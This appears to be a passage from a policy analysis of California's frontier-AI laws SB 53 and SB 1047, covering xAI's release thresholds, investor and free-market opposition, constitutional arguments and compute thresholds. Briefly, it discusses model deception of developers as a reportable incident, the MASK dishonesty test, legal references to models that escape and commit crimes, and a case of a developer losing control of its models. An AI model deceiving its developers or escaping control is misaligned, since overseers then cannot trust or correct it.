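On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) issued a framework that it said complied with the law. The framework set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry set. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

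Neither limit was demanding. A model could lie in 49 percent of the MASK tests and still pass. If a model just inside the first limit had a 4.9 percent chance of answering each restricted question, someone who asked 20 of them would have about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. That estimate assumes the attempts are independent, which rewordings of one question would not be. A single answer might also be of little use.

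Both limits also concerned how a model behaves, whereas SB 53 requires developers to explain how they decide that a model's capabilities have become dangerous. xAI named several tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, including one on practical virology, but did not say what score on any of them would trigger stronger safeguards.

Still, outsiders could have checked these limits. If a released model had scored 55 percent for dishonesty on MASK, anyone could have shown that xAI had broken its promise. They can no longer do so under the new framework that xAI (2026) introduced on 30 June. xAI now promises to proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable, after reviewing "risk tiers" and safety margins for which it gives no figures.

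xAI's June framework drops the only two numerical conditions for release. This looks like a material change, and SB 53 requires developers to publish their reasons for such changes. The June framework has no change log and no longer mentions California's law, so if it replaced the December version for the purposes of SB 53, xAI needed to give its reasons somewhere else.

In other respects xAI tightened its commitments. In December it had left open the possibility of releasing a model if the benefits outweighed the risks found through a benchmark. It had also said only that it "may notify" law enforcement of an imminent threat. In June it promised to send authorities any incident report the law required, on time. On cyberattacks, it judged in December that its models were less capable than a human professional, and it relied on training them to refuse. In June it wrote that frontier models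 could already give attackers meaningful help, and it listed filters and monitoring among its defenses.

### Whether earlier disclosure predicts tolerance

The developers discussed so far took positions on SB 53 ranging from Anthropic's endorsement to OpenAI's request for a safe harbor. Because all of them had a safety framework by then, we can't tell from their reactions whether already publishing one makes a company more likely to tolerate a law that requires it.

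The companies differed more in 2024. Google adopted its first framework that May, after Anthropic and OpenAI, while Meta, Microsoft and xAI had not yet published theirs. Of the three with frameworks, Anthropic cautiously favored the amended SB 1047, and OpenAI and Google opposed it. Among those without, Meta opposed the bill and Musk supported it. These positions show no link between having a framework and supporting the bill, though there are too few cases to establish one.

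Google had a framework in both years, so the content of the bills better explains why it opposed SB 1047 but took no public position of its own on SB 53, which the California Assembly analysis called "much narrower than its predecessor". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that elsewhere, too, the strictest proposals had stalled while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

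Earlier disclosure probably mattered because it gave lawmakers a standard that large developers could meet cheaply. If so, these companies would probably resist a bill that required something they did not already do. Consistent with that prediction, BSA, whose members included Microsoft, objected to independent audits in August 2025, and in 2026 the Future of Life Institute found that some developers' new frameworks still lacked them.

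## Venture investors and the argument about startups

Venture capital firms buy stakes in young companies and profit if those companies grow, so laws that hold startups back could reduce their returns. Several of the best-known firms publicly opposed SB 1047, but none of them registered a position on SB 53.

### Andreessen Horowitz's case against SB 1047

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) said in a letter to Wiener dated 2 August 2024 that it had invested in nearly 100 companies that develop AI. Jaikumar Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal officer, argued that SB 1047 would expose those companies to new liability, discourage open models and drive investment out of California.

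The July version of the bill required developers to certify, under penalty of perjury, what critical harms their models might cause and whether their precautions might fail. Ramaswamy wrote that executives could not know which remote dangers to include, so their lawyers would tell them to list everything, which would make the certificates less informative. He also objected to the Attorney General's power to seek penalties and have a model shut down, because startups that had built products on the model could suddenly lose access to it.

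Wiener had argued that ordinary tort law already let people sue developers whose models caused harm. Ramaswamy replied that tort law rarely reaches software developers, because contracts with users tend to block negligence claims for purely economic losses. His reply was mostly irrelevant to a bill about mass casualties and large-scale damage, but he was right that the penalties and the shutdown power went beyond tort law.

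Startups often rely on open models, whose weights anyone can download, because they are cheaper than closed ones. Ramaswamy read the July text as requiring developers to be able to shut down every copy of a covered model. Nobody can do that once other people have downloaded the model. Wiener said the requirement applied only to copies within the developer's control, and that limit was clear in the version lawmakers passed.

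Ramaswamy noted that Apple and Meta were withholding some AI products from the European Union because of its regulations, and he expected developers to leave California for similar reasons. The idea that they could escape the bill by leaving is hard to reconcile with his constitutional complaint that it applied to developers with no connection to California. If courts refused to apply the bill outside the state, moving might work, but then the bill would not burden outsiders in the way he feared.

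### The disputed claims

Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, organized its own letter against SB 1047. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024) reported that more than 130 founders signed it, while ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* counted over 140 companies. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) accused Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) of misleading founders about the bill.

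The worst error was Y Combinator's claim that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Perjury requires a knowingly false statement, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not have been perjury. Ramaswamy conceded in August that Wiener was "generally correct" about this, but argued that fear of prosecution would still deter developers. Lawmakers removed the perjury provision later that month.

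Y Combinator also wrote that companies outside California would be free of the bill's burdens. Wiener replied that the bill covered any developer doing business in the state. Ramaswamy pointed out that the text contained no such condition, so Wiener was relying on how courts usually apply state laws.

Wiener overstated his case in places. He said the bill did not cover startups, but it had no revenue threshold, so it would have covered a startup that spent over $100 million training a large enough model. He also said the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophe, but three weeks later Anthropic read the July text as allowing some lawsuits before any harm.

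Ramaswamy's evidence that the bill would cover many startups was weak, however. He wrote that early-stage startups routinely spent more than $100 million on training, but his examples were startups that had raised that much. He also said that three existing models exceeded a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, but he counted the total computing used to train models such as Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The threshold applied to the computing used to fine-tune a model that the bill already covered. He wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Under the version that passed, modifying a covered model would have made a company subject to the law only if the fine-tuning was very large and expensive.

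Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that both firms also portrayed SB 1047 as an attempt by the leading AI companies to keep out competitors, and pointed out that no large technology company publicly supported the bill. The opposition of OpenAI, Meta and Google is good evidence that they did not plan it, but a law that large companies oppose can still burden small companies more.

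### Other investors in 2024

More than 150 organizations and individuals, including several venture capital firms, opposed SB 1047, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) names the investors Garry Tan and Ron Conway among the bill's influential opponents. Conway had supported Newsom politically.

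The National Venture Capital Association, which represents hundreds of firms and the companies they fund, asked Newsom on 12 September to veto the bill. NVCA (2024) warned of inconsistent rules, compliance costs and liability, but did not discuss any specific provision.

After the veto of SB 1047, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, called it the worst AI bill of the year because it would have made developers liable (Brice, 2024, *A16z's Martin Casado says he doesn't want to drive the AI regulation*). He said such liability was "maybe" worthwhile for AI but would break with decades of software policy. He also admitted that as a venture capitalist he had "a bias" and should not have been leading the debate.

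### The firm's view of SB 53

SB 53 dropped most of what Ramaswamy had attacked.

| Ramaswamy's objection in 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Certification under penalty of perjury | None |
| Shutdown capability and court-ordered shutdowns | None |
| Mandatory audits without agreed standards | None |
| Confidential reports open to public records requests | Incident reports and internal-use summaries exempt |
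| A state agency could redefine which models are covered | Only the legislature can |
| Regulates developers instead of harmful uses | Still regulates developers |
| No stated connection between developers and California | None in the definition of a frontier developer |

In response to the signing, Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, praised the law's provisions for startups but criticized it for regulating how AI is developed, Lima-Strong reported. He thought this risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players".

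McCune's statement did not explain how the law would squeeze out startups despite its $500 million revenue threshold. The law could do so in at least four ways.

SB 53's basic duties for smaller frontier developers are light, and these developers face no fine for neglecting them. Incident reporting is the hardest duty, because a company with no lawyer may struggle to judge whether a model's deceptive behavior counts as a reportable incident.

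More startups will probably cross the computing threshold. In 2024, Ramaswamy cited an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, a company whose largest model took 10^25 operations to train would reach 10^26 in about 20 months. Crossing the threshold would add little work for most of these startups, unless lawmakers later lowered the revenue threshold or added to the basic duties.

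A developer whose revenue passes $500 million takes on the heavier duties the following year. If those duties cost $4 million a year, as assumed in the discussion of Anthropic's costs, few growing companies would have reason to hold back sales to avoid them, because an extra $20 million in sales at a 20 percent profit margin would cover the cost. The duties are a real burden for a company with high revenue and no profit, but their cost is modest compared with that of training frontier models.

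Copying by other states is the route with the most evidence from 2026. By September, New York and Illinois also had frontier AI safety laws, according to *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from Scott Wiener's office. The cost of complying with several laws depends on how much they differ. In the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis, New York's bill required incident reports within 72 hours and SB 53 required them within 15 days. A company could meet both deadlines by reporting to both states within 72 hours.

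Startups would have more to fear from a state that copied SB 53's duties without its revenue threshold. The New York bill at that stage applied based on the cost of training a model, so it could have put heavier duties on a startup with little revenue.

Large developers might recover their compliance costs from the startups that use their models. If a developer with $7 billion in revenue spent $4 million a year on compliance and raised all its prices by the same percentage to cover it, a startup paying $1 million a year for its models would pay about $570 more. A developer with $500 million in revenue would have to charge the same startup $8,000 more. Neither increase would force a startup that can spend $1 million on models out of the market.

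Startups could also suffer if developers release fewer open models, though there is little sign that SB 53 has caused this. In July 2026, Y Combinator and more than 200 other companies signed a letter defending open models. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) read the letter as a response to possible restrictions from the federal government, not California.

No public figures appear to exist on what SB 53 has cost any startup, so these estimates rest on assumptions. The firm's best empirical evidence comes from Europe. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) cites a study which found that Europe's privacy law cut small companies' profits by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. This supports the general claim that paperwork favors large companies, but the European law imposes substantial duties on small companies, which SB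 53 largely spares.

### The dormant Commerce Clause

Andreessen Horowitz also argues that the Constitution limits state regulation of AI development. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred from this that states may not obstruct that commerce too severely, even where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

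Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, and Ramaswamy published their argument on 2 September 2025, eleven days before the Senate approved the final version of SB 53. They criticized other bills, including New York's and a California bill on discrimination by AI systems, but did not name SB 53. Their argument can still be tested against SB 53, because they objected to disclosure rules and to state regulation of developers in general.

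Perault and Ramaswamy describe three limits on state laws:

- A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states.
- It may not burden interstate commerce in a way that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. Courts call this the *Pike* test, after a 1970 case.
- It may not regulate conduct that takes place entirely outside its borders.

The main recent precedent is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in cruel confinement, wherever the farm was. The Supreme Court ruled against the pork producers, who had challenged the ban because farmers in other states would bear most of the cost.

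Five justices rejected the challenge, but for different reasons. Four of them thought the producers had not shown a substantial enough burden on interstate commerce. Three, including two of those four, thought judges had no sound way to weigh economic costs against Californians' moral objections to cruelty. The Court also held that a state law is not automatically invalid just because it affects business in other states.

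The *Pike* test survived, which leaves the firm some room to make its argument. Perault and Ramaswamy note that six justices wanted to keep the test. They also write that the four dissenters would have struck down the California law, but this overstates the dissenters' position, which was to send the case back for a lower court to apply the test.

#### Applying the doctrine to SB 53

The weakest ground for challenging SB 53 is that it discriminates against out-of-state developers. The law applies the same rules to developers in California and elsewhere, and several of the largest are based in California. Perault and Ramaswamy accept that the limit on such discrimination matters little for most recent AI bills.

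A challenge based on excessive burden would also be difficult. If ten companies each spent $4 million a year on the heavier duties, the total would be $40 million. The dissenters in *Ross* were concerned about costs of $290 million to $348 million, and even those were not enough to win the case.

Perault and Ramaswamy could reply that even a small burden is excessive if the law achieves nothing. They argue that paperwork requirements don't make models safer, and that a malicious developer could comply and still release harmful technology. SB 53's benefits are hard to measure. But under the *Pike* test, challengers must show that the burden is clearly excessive, so California would not have to prove that the law prevents catastrophes. It could argue that residents benefit from knowing how companies manage serious risks, and that companies are more likely to keep promises the state can enforce.

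The firm's argument about compliance options is more original. In *Ross*, farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers lack these choices because nobody can keep an open model out of one state, and a company cannot publish risk assessments that apply only to California. They add that many AI products are free, so developers cannot pass on the cost by raising prices.

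These points would matter more if SB 53 required changes to the models themselves, but it sets no training standard. Ramaswamy said in a16z's *Who Regulates AI?* that no company could feasibly train a model to 50 different state standards, and he is probably right. Under SB 53, though, a company can publish one framework online without changing what it sells in Texas or Ohio. The heavier duties apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, have more than $500 million in revenue.

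The strongest constitutional objection concerns conduct outside California. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer does not mention the state, so as written it could include a company that trains its models in Seattle and never does business in California. A court could avoid the problem by reading the law more narrowly, under the presumption that state laws do not apply beyond the state's borders, which Ramaswamy himself cited in his 2024 letter. That reading would protect the Seattle company but not large developers that sell to Californians.

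Perault and Ramaswamy also cite a 2025 federal appeals court decision that struck down a Minnesota law on drug prices because it controlled sales outside the state. SB 53 exerts weaker control, because it requires companies to describe decisions they make outside California but does not regulate the price or terms of any sale.

Kevin Frazier, a law scholar who joined the firm's conversation on *Who Regulates AI?*, objected that people outside California must live with its decisions without voting on them. He compared state rules on AI development to letting California redesign every car's engine. He hesitated to count SB 53 among these rules, adding "depending on who you ask" when he named it. His objection applies more to a law that dictates how developers train models than to one like SB 53, which requires them to publish and follow their own plans.

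The firm might have a stronger argument under the First Amendment than under the dormant Commerce Clause, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak and SB 53 relies heavily on compelled disclosure. Perault and Ramaswamy mention federal appeals decisions that found that comparable disclosure rules for social media companies burdened free speech.

### Who else took a position on SB 53

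Y Combinator, the National Venture Capital Association and Ron Conway do not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53. In September 2025, Transformer speculated that Conway could persuade Newsom to veto the bill, but did not report that he tried. Because opponents did most of their lobbying in private, these investors' silence is weak evidence that they accepted the law.

The American Innovators Network, which says it represents "Little Tech", criticized SB 53 a month after Newsom signed it. In *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, the network's executive director, Day (2025), acknowledged that the law "creates some AI transparency" but warned that 50 different state regimes would burden innovators in "small labs and garages" and push them overseas. She did not mention the law's $500 million threshold, and startups working out of garages do not train models with more than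 10^26 operations. Her concern makes more sense as a prediction about future state laws than as a description of SB 53.

Day did not disclose who funds the network. She used Andreessen Horowitz's term for startups, but that does not show that the firm funds the network.

Some investors supported SB 53. Trevi Digital Assets Fund registered in favor of it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, from Scott Wiener's office, quotes the chief executive of Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment firm, as saying that smart guardrails "don't slow innovation—they supercharge it". Neither is a typical Silicon Valley venture firm, so their support does not show that the wider industry had changed its position.

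Several startups backed the bill too, including Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, and Scorecard, which serves companies that build AI agents. Elicit's chief executive, Andreas Stuhlmüller, said the law would provide evidence for better policy decisions. Scorecard's chief executive, Darius Emrani, compared it to the transparency rules that he believed had made self-driving cars safer. These companies probably had little to lose, since SB 53 does not cover startups that only build on other companies' models. But most AI startups are in that position, and any costs that model developers passed on to their customers would reach them.

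## Free-market analysts for and against the law

Most of the market-oriented analysts who wrote about SB 1047 opposed it, but they split over SB 53. Dean Ball, one of the earliest critics of SB 1047, thought SB 53 was worth passing. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the law after Newsom signed it. Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier, two persistent critics of state AI laws, wanted California to leave frontier AI to Congress. None of them registered as an opponent of the bill, so the evidence for their positions comes from essays, columns and testimony. Most of the opposing texts do not mention SB 53.

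### Dean Ball on SB 1047

In February 2024, the week Wiener introduced SB 1047, Ball argued in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, published in his AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, that the bill would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models". He was reading the first draft, which differed a good deal from the bill lawmakers passed. The draft required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability, such as helping someone cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A developer that could do so certified the model under penalty of perjury. Otherwise, it had to follow a longer set of rules, which Ball thought would make the model hard to sell and impossible to release openly.

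Ball's main objection was that nobody can rule out the misuse of a general-purpose tool. To show this, he had GPT-4 write an email in which the IT director of a wastewater plant tells all employees to reset their passwords. A hacker could add a malicious link to the email and send it to the staff, and the model cannot tell a real IT director from a fake one. He asked whether Apple could guarantee that nobody would ever do serious harm with a MacBook it had not yet built.

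The email was weaker evidence than Ball suggested. The draft covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model, and a hacker could easily write a short note about passwords without AI. His point about timing was stronger. Developers can forecast a model's general performance before they train it, but not every specific skill it will have.

In April Ball sent a shorter version to the economics blog Marginal Revolution, which published it as *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)* (2024). SB 1047 referred to models that commit crimes on their own and to model weights that "escape" from data centers, which Ball called "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". On a Lawfare podcast he agreed that the bill was in some sense an attempt to legislate for all Americans. By then he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented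 research center at George Mason University. The newsletter From the New World announced that he had helped draft a federal bill to preempt such state laws.

Lawmakers later removed the perjury provision, replaced the near-certainty standard that Ball had objected to with one of reasonable care, and limited the bill to models above fixed thresholds of computing and cost. Ball was still critical after the veto, describing SB 1047 as "a sweeping bill" that had tried to do too much, according to the Alexander Hamilton Institute, where he is a board member.

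Other free-market groups also objected to how Wiener had written the bill. Texas Public Policy Foundation's *The California Approach* accused lawmakers of shutting out key stakeholders. Wiener gave a different account on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), saying he had published an outline of the bill in 2023 and circulated a draft to people who later opposed it, but had heard little back. That is his own recollection, but the published outline shows that he did not work entirely in private.

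Frazier said on another Lawfare podcast that opinions on SB 1047 had become a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community. SB 53 was milder, and analysts could judge it with less of that pressure.

### Ball on SB 53

Ball had left his job as an AI adviser in the Trump White House by the summer of 2025. He reviewed SB 53 and New York's similar bill, the RAISE Act, in Hyperdimensional's *What's up with the States?* and called both "technically sophisticated" because their drafters mostly understood what AI developers can do.

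Ball contrasted SB 53's requirements with new laws on AI and mental health. Illinois had banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and had defined therapy as services designed to improve someone's mental health. Ball could not see how a developer would comply if a user told a chatbot that they felt lonely and would like help with their mood. SB 53 requires things developers can plainly do, such as writing down their safety procedures and reporting serious incidents.

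Ball had himself argued for transparency rules that apply to certain kinds of companies rather than certain kinds of models, because such rules put little risk on startups. He also liked that developers write their own safety protocols and don't need an official's approval. He called this arrangement, in which the state enforces rules that each company has made for itself, "pseudoregulatory." He thought the two bills might be useful in diplomacy, by giving the United States a lighter standard to offer other governments in place of the European Union's Code of Practice.

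He was reading a draft that still included audits, and the final version dealt with several of his reservations:

- **Incident reports.** Ball expected the definition of a critical safety incident to produce "a ton of mandatory reports". He suggested counting a model's deception of its developer only when it posed a material risk. The enacted law counts it only when it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.
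- **Danger thresholds.** The draft required a report whenever a model first crossed one of its developer's own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI would probably have had to report GPT-5.3-Codex on that ground in February 2026. The enacted law has no such trigger.
- **Audits.** He feared that auditors would reduce the protocols to box-checking. Lawmakers dropped the audits.
- **Shutdown plans.** The draft asked developers to disclose whether they could promptly shut down their models, whom they would notify and how fast. Ball found this "rather prescriptive". The enacted law asks more generally how a developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents.

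The law Newsom signed was closer to Ball's preferences than the draft Ball had praised. There is no evidence that lawmakers made these changes because of him, and the trade associations had also asked for some of them.

The narrower wording on deception also had a drawback. OpenAI probably had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion, mainly because of the phrase "materially increased". Ball had worried about too many reports, but a clause much like the one he proposed may have kept a serious incident out of the reporting system.

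Ball's remaining reservations also apply to the enacted law. It concentrates on catastrophes rather than the AI harms the public mostly experiences today. It is written for frontier developers that make software, although some might make robots by 2030. Later legislatures could also easily add heavier rules to it. Ball wasn't sure whose problems the two bills solved, or how to explain their value to a taxpayer. But he thought governments should take unlikely disasters seriously, and he found these ones "believable enough".

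In early September, Ball told Transformer that SB 53 had roughly a 75 percent chance of becoming law by the end of the month. Newsom signed it on September 29. Ball doubted that mandatory disclosures about biological risk would make the average American trust AI companies more, but added, "That doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing." Transformer linked this remark to the lack of federal leadership on AI safety.

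Ball's position shifted mostly because SB 53 left out nearly everything he had attacked in 2024. But he also wrote about the risks differently. In 2024 he mocked a bill for mentioning AI systems that escape and commit crimes, and a year later he accepted loss of control as a reasonable subject for a law. The Hugging Face intrusion suggests his later view was better, because OpenAI did lose control of its models, although the damage was far below either bill's definition of a catastrophe.

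### The Reason Foundation's case

In *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, published soon after the signing, the Reason Foundation called SB 53 "already a better first step" than the "heavy-handed" SB 1047.

The foundation approved of how few companies the law covers and of California's starting with disclosure before writing further rules. Experts do not yet agree on how to define dangerous behavior in an AI model, so a legislature that prescribed particular tests in 2025 would have been guessing. Incident reports and published risk assessments could show later lawmakers which problems are real and which rules might address them. The foundation expected disclosure to lead to rules "around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

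This is a good argument for disclosure, but SB 53 follows it imperfectly, because developers don't have to report most kinds of critical safety incident until someone has suffered harm.

The foundation also praised the law for aligning with national and international safety standards instead of creating separate ones for California. That description is generous, because the law requires large developers to explain how they use such standards but not to meet any of them.

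SB 53 also added less bureaucracy than the foundation implied. The law requires the California Department of Technology to recommend changes to its definitions. The foundation called the department "newly created", but it already existed when Ball criticized SB 1047 in February 2024.

### The compute threshold after four years

The first of the foundation's two worries was that the threshold of 10^26 operations would become outdated, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. The foundation said that efficiency doubles every 16 months. At that rate, matching a model that originally took 10^26 operations would take half as many 16 months later.

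| Months from the start | Operations needed to match the original 10^26 model | What 10^26 operations achieve, measured in original operations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 16 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 32 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^26 |
| 48 | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^26 |

If the computing needed to match a given model halves every 16 months, a developer could match it after four years with an eighth of the original computing. Counting from January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, the law would by January 2030 not cover models that would have needed between one and eight times its computing threshold in 2026. Even OpenAI or Google could release such a model without a transparency report, because it would not count as a frontier model. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If the computing needed halved every eight months, a developer would need only a sixty-fourth of it after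 four years.

The computing threshold was already old when SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Ball thought SB 1047's figure probably came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023. At the foundation's rate, the computing needed for the same capability fell by about two-thirds between those dates.

The threshold will also cover models that are no longer near the frontier. At the 4.1-fold annual growth that Ramaswamy cited in 2024, the computing used to train a leading model would increase about 280-fold in four years. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 would then have used less than half a percent as much computing as a leading one.

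How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. If a model becomes dangerous once it reaches a fixed level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a pathogen, then a growing number of dangerous models will fall below the threshold. If the danger comes mainly from new abilities, they will usually appear first in the largest models, which the law will still cover. SB 53 is meant to address both kinds of danger, so the foundation was right to worry.

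Lawmakers could cut the threshold by about 40 percent every year to keep it at the same level of capability. The Department of Technology will advise them annually from 2027, but the foundation doubted that the department could persuade them to act that often. Each cut would also bring smaller companies under the law, widening the narrow scope that the foundation admired.

The first draft of SB 1047 had avoided the problem by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Ball attacked that provision, pointing out that small open models were already matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at a fraction of its size, so a test based on performance would soon cover startups. Ball and the foundation were describing the same trend, and each saw one side of the tradeoff. A performance test keeps up with technology but may leave small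 developers unsure in advance whether they are covered, while a computing threshold is easy to check but gradually stops measuring what lawmakers care about.

### Whether the reports become a formality

The foundation also worried that companies would file reports that disclosed little. It singled out the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use of their models, which large developers must file "even when nothing has changed", and warned of "bureaucratic sludge". The foundation overstated how rigid this duty is, because the law lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. But it was right that the summaries will be useful only if the Office of Emergency Services studies them.

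On the podcast, Frazier and colleagues discussed whether a company could comply by saying it had no safety policy. Wiener agreed that it could, but expected public embarrassment to deter companies from doing so. His answer doesn't fit the enacted text, which requires large developers to have a framework, though they need not promise much in it.

Advocates of stronger rules make a related complaint. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could identify a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on the market and still have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it. That is correct unless the company's own framework promises to reduce it. Chamber of Progress had made a similar point, that the law punishes missing paperwork instead of harm, but used it to argue against the bill rather than for stronger rules.

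The first year's evidence on this is incomplete. The state's anonymized reports on incidents and whistleblowers are not due until January 2027, and the internal-use summaries are confidential, so outsiders can judge only what the companies publish. Some of what they have published has been useful. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own framework only because the framework and the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex were both public. Meta also published a preparedness report with its Muse Spark model.

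Google's one-paragraph section on governance and the xAI framework that dropped the company's only numerical limits also support the foundation's fear. Developers were still disclosing information in 2026, but the law had not stopped a developer from making its promises harder to check.

### Which opponents were writing about SB 53

Thierer is a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Frazier is a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law. In late August 2025, they criticized SB 53 in R Street's *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, doubting that the bill was as "light touch" as its supporters claimed. Citing Chamber of Progress, they said it would apply to all "large developers", a term the Attorney General would define later.

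Their complaint was partly right at the time. The draft did define the term by revenue, but it let the Attorney General change the definition. Lawmakers soon reserved that power for themselves. The California Assembly analysis of the amended bill called its approach "very light-touch".

An R Street Institute columnist returned to the law after the signing, in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*. The column opens with warnings that SB 53 could expose trade secrets and impose heavy compliance costs. The columnist then reveals that ChatGPT largely wrote the opening paragraphs, and endorses them. A chatbot's summary of other people's objections is poor evidence about the law, even with the columnist's endorsement.

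The columnist argued that government should regulate AI "as little as possible", because regulators are less skilled than the people they regulate. This argument applies less to SB 53 than to most regulation, since the companies write the technical rules themselves. The columnist also thought that most of California's new AI laws were "manageable for the industry", though likely to do gradual damage.

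Thierer and Frazier testified to a House subcommittee on 18 September 2025, after the legislature had passed SB 53 and before Newsom signed it. Neither Thierer (2025) nor Frazier (2025) mentioned the bill. But both wanted Congress to take charge of frontier AI development, so SB 53 is the kind of law they opposed.

The connection is weaker for Reason magazine, which the Reason Foundation publishes. Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* appeared after the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI rules in the summer of 2025. It quoted Thierer and three other analysts: Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute and Ryan Hauser of Mercatus. Chilson cited California's privacy regulations as an example, and Rinehart criticized New York's RAISE Act for "checking boxes". None of the quoted remarks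 concerned SB 53, so the magazine's warning about California is compatible with the foundation's praise for the law.

The advocacy group Alliance for the Future also objected to two other California laws, telling the federal government in *AFTF's Comment on State Laws Having Adverse Effects* (2025) that they harmed interstate commerce. One requires companies to provide tools for detecting AI-generated media, and the other requires some bots to identify themselves. The group was responding to a request for examples of state laws and filed its comment two weeks before Newsom signed SB 53, so its omission of SB 53 is only weak evidence that it accepted the bill.

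The Cato Institute and the Abundance Institute do not appear to have taken a public position on SB 53. The remarks by Ball and Hauser as Mercatus fellows are not a Mercatus position either. Free-market opposition to SB 53 was therefore more limited than opposition to state AI laws as a whole.

### State experiments and national spillover

Defenders of state laws often call the states laboratories, because one state can try a policy and the others can learn from the result. Chilson replied in *Reason* that "once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment". Thierer quoted a more precise version of this objection from a 1997 *Cato Journal* article on internet regulation, in which Dan Burk argued that if companies apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, no other state can try a lighter approach.

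Burk's point holds for SB 53, because a framework published for California is online for everyone, so Texas cannot find out how these companies would behave without disclosure. But this spillover does Texans little harm, since they can read the documents for free and a few large companies bear most of the direct cost. Chilson's privacy example was more serious because, by his account, those rules had forced companies across the country to re-engineer their products.

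Frazier told Congress that state rules on AI development would change the product itself. He said California's ban on pork from cruelly confined pigs had not altered the meat, but a model trained to meet one state's requirements would differ from one trained to meet another's. Like Ramaswamy's point about 50 state standards, this objection does not apply to SB 53, which sets no requirements for training. A company might add a safeguard for all its users because it had promised one in its framework, but that would be its own choice.

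Analysts disagree more fundamentally about what states may do while Congress does nothing. Frazier argued that federal inaction on a national issue cannot give states permission to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, described SB 53 as filling a void left by Congress, and Ball seems to have taken a similar view.

Frazier's own testimony makes waiting for a federal law look risky. He said that AI had made biological weapons easier to create and that defenses had not kept up. If he is right, a state law that requires companies to disclose how they handle the danger has some value even if a federal law would be better. It would have less value if it delayed a federal law, but Frazier did not argue that it would.

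Thierer added that state officials lack the technical expertise and classified information to oversee frontier models. He cited a 2024 article that Ball had co-written, although Ball had just told Transformer that SB 53 might be worth doing. Ball's two positions conflict less than they seem to, because SB 53 does not require the state to test models. The same point answered Lehane's version of the objection.

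The two sides were also close on what the rules should contain. Thierer told Congress that light federal rules could include "new transparency requirements or tailored liability rules". In their August article, he and Frazier praised a proposal to give legal protection to developers that commit to "transparent reporting and auditing". That week's version of SB 53 included the reporting and auditing but not the legal protection. Thierer and Frazier objected mainly to California being the one to impose such rules.

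Analysts on both sides predicted a patchwork of state laws. The Reason Foundation pointed out that New York's bill also used training costs, while a Michigan bill would have covered companies that spent $100 million in a year and $5 million on a single model. The foundation wrote that compliance would become even harder if five or ten more states chose their own definitions.

New York, by contrast, moved closer to California. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, the two states' approaches differed markedly until an amendment to New York's, which became law in March 2026, brought them into close alignment. One state is limited evidence, especially since Illinois added audits and Massachusetts considered stricter rules. But the amendment does show that a state law can become a model for others, as the foundation had hoped SB 53 would.

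### Paperwork and company size

Thierer told Congress that "paperwork favors the powerful", a line from an interview with Jennifer Pahlka, who writes about how government works, meaning that companies with money get through the forms and companies without it give up. In August he and Frazier had said that a slight change to a privacy policy can cost $6,000 in legal fees, while a typical startup has about $55,000 a month for operations.

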